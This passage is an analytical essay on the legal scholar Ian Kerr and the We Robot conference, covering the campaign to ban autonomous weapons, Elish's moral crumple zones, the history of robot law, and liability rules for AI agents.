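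The argument for using robots as weapons is very similar to the argument for expert robots. If a machine killed fewer civilians than soldiers did, more civilians would die if soldiers were sent instead. Kerr rejected that reasoning for weapons. In BetaKit's *Canadian AI experts urge for global ban on killer robots*, he said that delegating life-or-death decisions to machines crosses a moral line and "can never be justified merely on the basis of efficacy".

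That is hard to reconcile with his work on medicine, because a machine in an emergency room also makes life-or-death decisions, and its efficacy was the only reason for trusting it. The best way to reconcile the two is to distinguish machines used to help the people they make decisions about from machines used to kill them. Even so, the civilians whom a more accurate weapon would spare have a strong reason to want it, so Kerr's principle could lead to more deaths if the machines proved better. Nobody should assume that they will, because an expert robot needs a track record, and a reliable one would be very hard to compile in a war.

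Peter Asaro's argument for a ban, in the final chapter of *Robot Law*, does not depend on how well the machines perform. As Sousa e Silva summarises it, Asaro relied on customary law and on the Martens Clause, which a Russian diplomat proposed for a treaty of 1899. Under the clause, where no specific rule applies, people remain protected by "the laws of humanity" and "the public conscience". Asaro concluded that humanitarian law rules out robots in warfare unless they are under meaningful human control. But scholars disagree about what the clause means, and "meaningful" is as hard to define for soldiers as for doctors, because an operator who approves every target the machine suggests has little control over it.

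### Kerr's campaign and the UN talks

Kerr and Szilagyi's chapter in the same book called for an international agreement but, according to Sousa e Silva, took no strong view on what it should contain. By November 2017, Kerr wanted a ban on weapons that remove meaningful human control over lethal force. In *Open Letter to the Prime Minister of Canada* (2017), Kerr and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Rich Sutton and Doina Precup asked Justin Trudeau to support one. More than 200 members of Canada's research community backed the call, according to the University of Ottawa's *An Open Letter to the Prime Minister of Canada*. The campaign's precedent was the Ottawa Treaty, the ban on landmines that Canada had initiated in 1996. The University of Ottawa recalled after Kerr's death that he had also addressed member states at the United Nations in support of a ban.

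The letter came eleven days before government experts met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. The treaty's members had agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and held informal expert meetings in each of the next three years, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

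The convention's 128 members were still talking in November 2026. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had set that year as the deadline for starting negotiations on an agreement, and seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed to begin. Members decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules, according to two EU diplomats.

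The International Committee of the Red Cross had asked for binding rules within a year. ICRC (2026) cited the convention's ban on blinding laser weapons, which states adopted before the lasers came into wide use. This was the We Robot founders' argument for starting early, applied to weapons. But autonomous weapons will be harder to ban than blinding lasers, because armies expect far more from them. Heller (2023) lists precision, speed and the protection of their own troops among the expected advantages, and puts American spending on unmanned-systems research at $18 billion between 2016 and 2020.

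Kerr and Szilagyi insisted that the spread of autonomous weapons was "evitable", and there may still be time to prevent it. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that armed drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in some conflicts, though armies have not deployed them widely. The states that would have to prevent their spread have so far agreed on very little. Early on 21 November, negotiators promised to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons, with a group of experts to report back in 2028. They left open whether the instrument's rules will be binding.

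## How far We Robot shaped robot law and AI governance

Kerr's campaign against autonomous weapons has not yet produced a ban. His influence, and We Robot's, is easier to see in what other people wrote and taught. Lawyers were already writing about robots before We Robot began, so the conference did not found robot law, but it did more than give them somewhere to meet. Its influence on the governance of today's AI systems is much harder to find.

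### Robot law before 2012

Kerr's own 1999 article on software agents, which cited even earlier work, counts against the story that We Robot founded the field. In 2011 Samir Chopra and the lawyer Laurence White published a book on the subject, *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, which covered contracts, agency law and legal personhood. Chopra was a discussant at the first We Robot a year later.

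Europeans were working on the same questions. The European Union funded a research project called RoboLaw, which supported Bertolini's *Robots as Products*, a 2013 paper on liability. Bertolini cited a 2011 article by Calo, but it predates We Robot, so the citation is not evidence of the conference's reach. Ugo Pagallo's book *The Laws of Robots*, on crimes, contracts and torts, also came out in 2013. Sousa e Silva was referring to Pagallo's book when he wrote in his 2016 review that *Robot Law* was "not the first of its kind".

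The two groups later overlapped. Pagallo edited *The Cambridge Handbook of the Law, Policy, and Regulation for Human–Robot Interaction* with Yueh-Hsuan Weng and Woodrow Barfield, who had been a commentator at We Robot 2013. Pagallo was an author at We Robot 2026.

Even We Robot's format had a model. According to Grossman's 2023 report, the founders partly copied the design of a conference for privacy scholars.

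### From conference papers to a book

The case for We Robot's influence is stronger once the conference began. Of the 14 chapters the publisher lists for *Robot Law*, nine match items on the 2012 programme and three more match papers in Robohub's coverage of the 2013 meeting. Counting all 12 as matches is slightly generous, because the chapter on open roboethics began as a work-in-progress talk and changed its title. The other two chapters are by Bryant Walker Smith and Peter Asaro, who both spoke in 2013 on papers whose titles differ from their chapters'. So every chapter has at least one author who had spoken at the first or second We Robot.

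This shows where the book came from, but not how much it mattered to anyone else. Its editors had founded the conference, so they naturally chose from what they had heard there.

There is also some evidence that the meetings changed people's minds. Woodrow Hartzog, a privacy scholar who co-wrote two of the chapters, has said that he arrived at the first We Robot believing "Robots are magic" and encountered William Smart's description of them as fancy hammers. Hartzog has since become a regular at the conference.

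### Moral crumple zones

Of the We Robot papers, Madeleine Clare Elish's on moral crumple zones has had the clearest influence outside the conference. Elish, a researcher at the Data & Society institute in New York, presented it in Miami on 1 April 2016, with Rebecca Crootof as discussant, according to the University of Miami School of Law. She posted a version online two days later and published it in a journal in 2019.

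A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the human operator absorbs the blame for an accident and so protects the reputation of the machine. Her most detailed example from aviation is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France and killed all 228 people on board:

1. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed. The autopilot could not work without them, so it handed control to the pilots.
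2. The handover also removed the automatic protection that normally stops a pilot from stalling the plane.
3. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up. The way to recover from a stall is to push it down.
4. The other junior pilot tried to take over, but the controls gave neither of them any physical sign of what the other was doing. One pushed forward while the other pulled back.
5. The plane met the oncoming air at so steep an angle that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the alarm returned, so the right move set off the warning.

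The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. American news reports focused on the pilots' loss of "cognitive control". A CNN story mentioned further down that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced them on this plane.

Elish traced the blame partly to the rules for certifying autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. Yet pilots who spend most of a flight watching a computer get less practice at flying, and people are bad at taking over at the last minute in an emergency.

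Elish accepted that the pilots had enough information to save the plane, and she did not think that every accident with a machine creates a moral crumple zone. For example, when a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Investigators had spent months on those accidents and found the manufacturer at fault before the public heard of them. Elish was also writing about public blame, not legal liability, although she thought that public blame could affect liability.

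In March 2018, two years after her talk, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the safety driver might face charges. Federal investigators then reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the Volvo's own safety features were off while Uber's system was driving. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and Uber never faced criminal charges.

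Teachers and scholars took up Elish's concept. H2O's online casebook *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) includes her article as a reading, and speakers at We Robot were still using her term in 2025. Its effect on policy is harder to establish. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and an article in JOLT Digest, from Harvard's law and technology journal, argues that ordering people to supervise systems they cannot reliably supervise will turn them into "the liability sponge" for the systems' defects, a phrase Elish also used. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report published by Data & Society, also argues that AI agents need more than a human in the loop.

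These arguments fit Elish's analysis very well, but that doesn't prove she inspired them. Engineers had been warning since at least the 1980s that people monitor automated systems badly, and Elish relied on their research. In 2015, she and Tim Hwang had also studied the history of lawsuits over autopilots. The idea started elsewhere, but We Robot gave it an early audience of lawyers.

### From robots to AI

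The founders wanted to get ahead of robots, and then software without a body arrived faster. The change shows in the titles of the papers at three meetings, counting any title that contains "robot", "robotic" or "robo-":

| Meeting | Papers | Titles that mention robots |
|---|---|---|
| Miami, 2012 | 12 | 9 |
| Windsor, 2025 | 14 | 3 |
| Berlin, 2026 | 15 | 5 |

No paper title in 2012 mentioned AI, while Windsor had a panel on AI governance and the We Robot (2026) programme had one on "AI Safety and assurance". Titles are only a crude measure of what papers cover, since Emily LaRosa's Berlin paper on "Curated Information Frameworks" was about automated apple picking.

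Wendy Grossman, who attended the conference, described the same change in her reports. In her net.wars summary of the 2019 meeting, she presented the nearest danger as the "pile of math that does some stuff" that people call AI, more than robots. By 2023 she felt that AI "had swallowed the robots", even though the participants had just visited Boston Dynamics to watch a robot do gymnastics. In *Predatory inclusion*, her report on the 2025 meeting, she wrote that the early enthusiasm had gone and that robots and AI now seemed like "something being done to us".

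*Robot Law. Volume II* (Calo, Froomkin and Thomasen, 2025) reflects this darker mood. Its eleven chapters include Elish's article and two that Kerr had co-written, one on medical AI and one on AI authors. Martin Holohan's 2025 review contrasts the first volume's foundational questions with the second's concern with systems that are already part of society and can act without obvious human decisions. Unlike the first volume, which ended with two chapters on war, the second has none. It covers deceptive robots, robot referees and the harm that platform algorithms do to marginalised communities. The opening chapter, by Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk, is titled "Robot rights? Let's talk about human welfare instead".

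The founders' claim to have started early is weaker for chatbots than for delivery robots and armed drones. Some of the old questions still carried over, especially who should pay when a system does something nobody predicted.

### Railways, balloons and AI agents

In Berlin, Calo and Veronica Paternolli of the University of Verona addressed that question in a paper on AI agents. Its title includes the phrase "a contingent case for negligence". Grossman's *The railway and the balloon* (2026) describes their argument.

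Suppose an AI agent controlling a building's heating turns it off in January, and a pipe bursts and floods the flat next door. Under a negligence rule, the neighbour gets compensation only if the company behind the agent failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability the company pays however careful it was.

American law has applied both strict liability and negligence to new machines. Nineteenth-century hot air balloons were hard to control, so a balloonist who came down in someone's backyard was strictly liable. Railways disrupted far more lives, but they ran predictably, and railway companies were liable only for negligence. If predictability were the only test, AI agents would look more like balloons, and their makers would be strictly liable.

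Paternolli and Calo argued that companies wanting the milder negligence rule should use AI agents to free people from "shadow work", rather than to replace workers and concentrate wealth. Shadow work is the small chores that businesses have pushed onto their customers for thirty years, such as retrieving bank statements or proving to a website that they are human.

This bargain makes some sense, because a negligence rule leaves some injured people to bear their own losses, and the public has more reason to accept that if it gets something in return. But the neighbour with the flooded flat gains nothing from the time the agent saved someone else. Grossman also doubted that companies would keep their side of the bargain, since web browsers and search engines came with similar promises and now serve their owners. A judge in the flood case can decide whether the company was careful, but has no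 good way to decide whether the AI industry has reduced the public's paperwork. A legislature could set that kind of condition more easily than a court.

Other lawyers question the choice between the two models. Abungu (2026) argues in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that unpredictability in advanced AI results from developers' choices and is not inherent. If so, a company partly decides whether its agent is like a railway or a balloon, and it should not benefit from having built a balloon. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would use different rules for different kinds of AI and harm, which seems more workable than applying one analogy to every agent.

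### Do writers on advanced AI cite We Robot?

Curtis Karnow, a judge, raised much the same foreseeability problem at We Robot in 2013. Lawyers can arrive at the same question separately, so citations are better evidence of influence than similarity, and here the link is weak.

Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) cites "Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw" by Calo, one of We Robot's founders, in its second footnote, but that is a law review article, not a paper from either of the first two conferences. Abungu cites a 2023 OpenAI paper and work by the AI governance researcher Alan Chan for background on AI agents. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) draws its account of product liability from tort scholars such as Abraham, Buiten and Sharkey.

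Of these articles, Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) makes the most interesting comparison with Kerr's work. In agency law, an employer or other principal can be liable for carelessly choosing, training or supervising an agent. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for the companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Kerr had turned to agency law for software in 1999, but Kolt's discussion of how to divide liability cites Scherer, Buiten and Cobbe instead.

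Four articles are too few to measure We Robot's influence, and a larger sample might show more of it. The conference also influences this literature through its participants. Christina Lee, who spoke at Windsor on remedies for algorithmic harm, later wrote *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (2025), which argues that agency law cannot yet deal with AI agents but that lawyers should adapt it.

### Careers and a prize

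Three people who wrote with Kerr or studied under him now teach in the field. Kristen Thomasen holds Windsor's Senior Chair of Law, Robotics and Society, according to the University of Ottawa. Katie Szilagyi teaches law at the University of Manitoba, and Jason Millar is at the University of Ottawa. Szilagyi and Millar both served on the programme committee for the Berlin conference.

AJung Moon came to the conference from engineering. She helped present the open roboethics project in 2012, and the next year Kerr moderated her panel on designing values into robots. In Berlin she was a discussant and co-wrote a paper on auditing AI systems. She is now at McGill University. Talented people might have had these careers without the conference, but a law school with a chair in robotics is a sign that the subject has become established.

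Two papers won the prize in Kerr's name in 2025. One was "AI Companions and Family Law" by Clare Huntington of Columbia University. She proposed using family law to think about the harm that artificial companions can do, because family lawyers already deal with emotional abuse and isolation. Kate Darling added that people in these relationships think they are talking to a chatbot "when they're really talking to a company". Family law may be a poor guide to that part of the problem because a company, unlike most abusive spouses, has a commercial motive and millions of users.

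Szilagyi and Marina Pavlović of the University of Ottawa shared the award (University of Ottawa, 2025). They argued that lawyers' use of generative AI to draft contracts further weakens people who already have to click "I agree" on terms they can't negotiate. Kerr had worried in 1999 about the missing "meeting of minds" in automated contracts, and he plausibly influenced this paper, since Szilagyi was his student and co-author. But the Windsor Law page lists Calo, Darling and Millar among the judges, so the prize is better evidence of a close community than of Kerr's reach outside it.

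### Tributes and evidence

Kerr also had a role in Canadian AI policy as chair of the AI & Society Advisory Council at CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. In a tribute published two days after his death, CIFAR called his qualities "foundational" to its AI and society programme, without naming a decision that he changed. CIFAR also says he was quoted by the Supreme Court of Canada and in the House of Commons, which is more useful than the praise because anyone can check it in the public record. Jotwell's obituary calls him "a giant" whose work often addressed questions years before others saw them. That is true of his work on software contracts, where the dates support it, but less clearly true of his other subjects.

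Publishers' endorsements deserve even more caution, but one contains a prediction. The philosopher Patrick Lin wrote that he would be surprised if any legal case in robotics "in the next decade or so" failed to refer to *Robot Law*. That decade is now over, so a search of court judgments would show how accurate his prediction was.

A similar search of the scholarship could settle most of the argument between the two views. If We Robot founded the field, people who never attended should keep citing its papers and should rarely cite Chopra and White, Pagallo or RoboLaw. We Robot authors should mostly cite one another if it was mainly a meeting place. Comparing the drafts posted before each meeting with the published versions would also show how much the discussants and the audience changed the papers. Maria Angel presented a study of this kind at We Robot, tracing changing ideas of privacy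 through twenty years of papers from the privacy scholars' conference.
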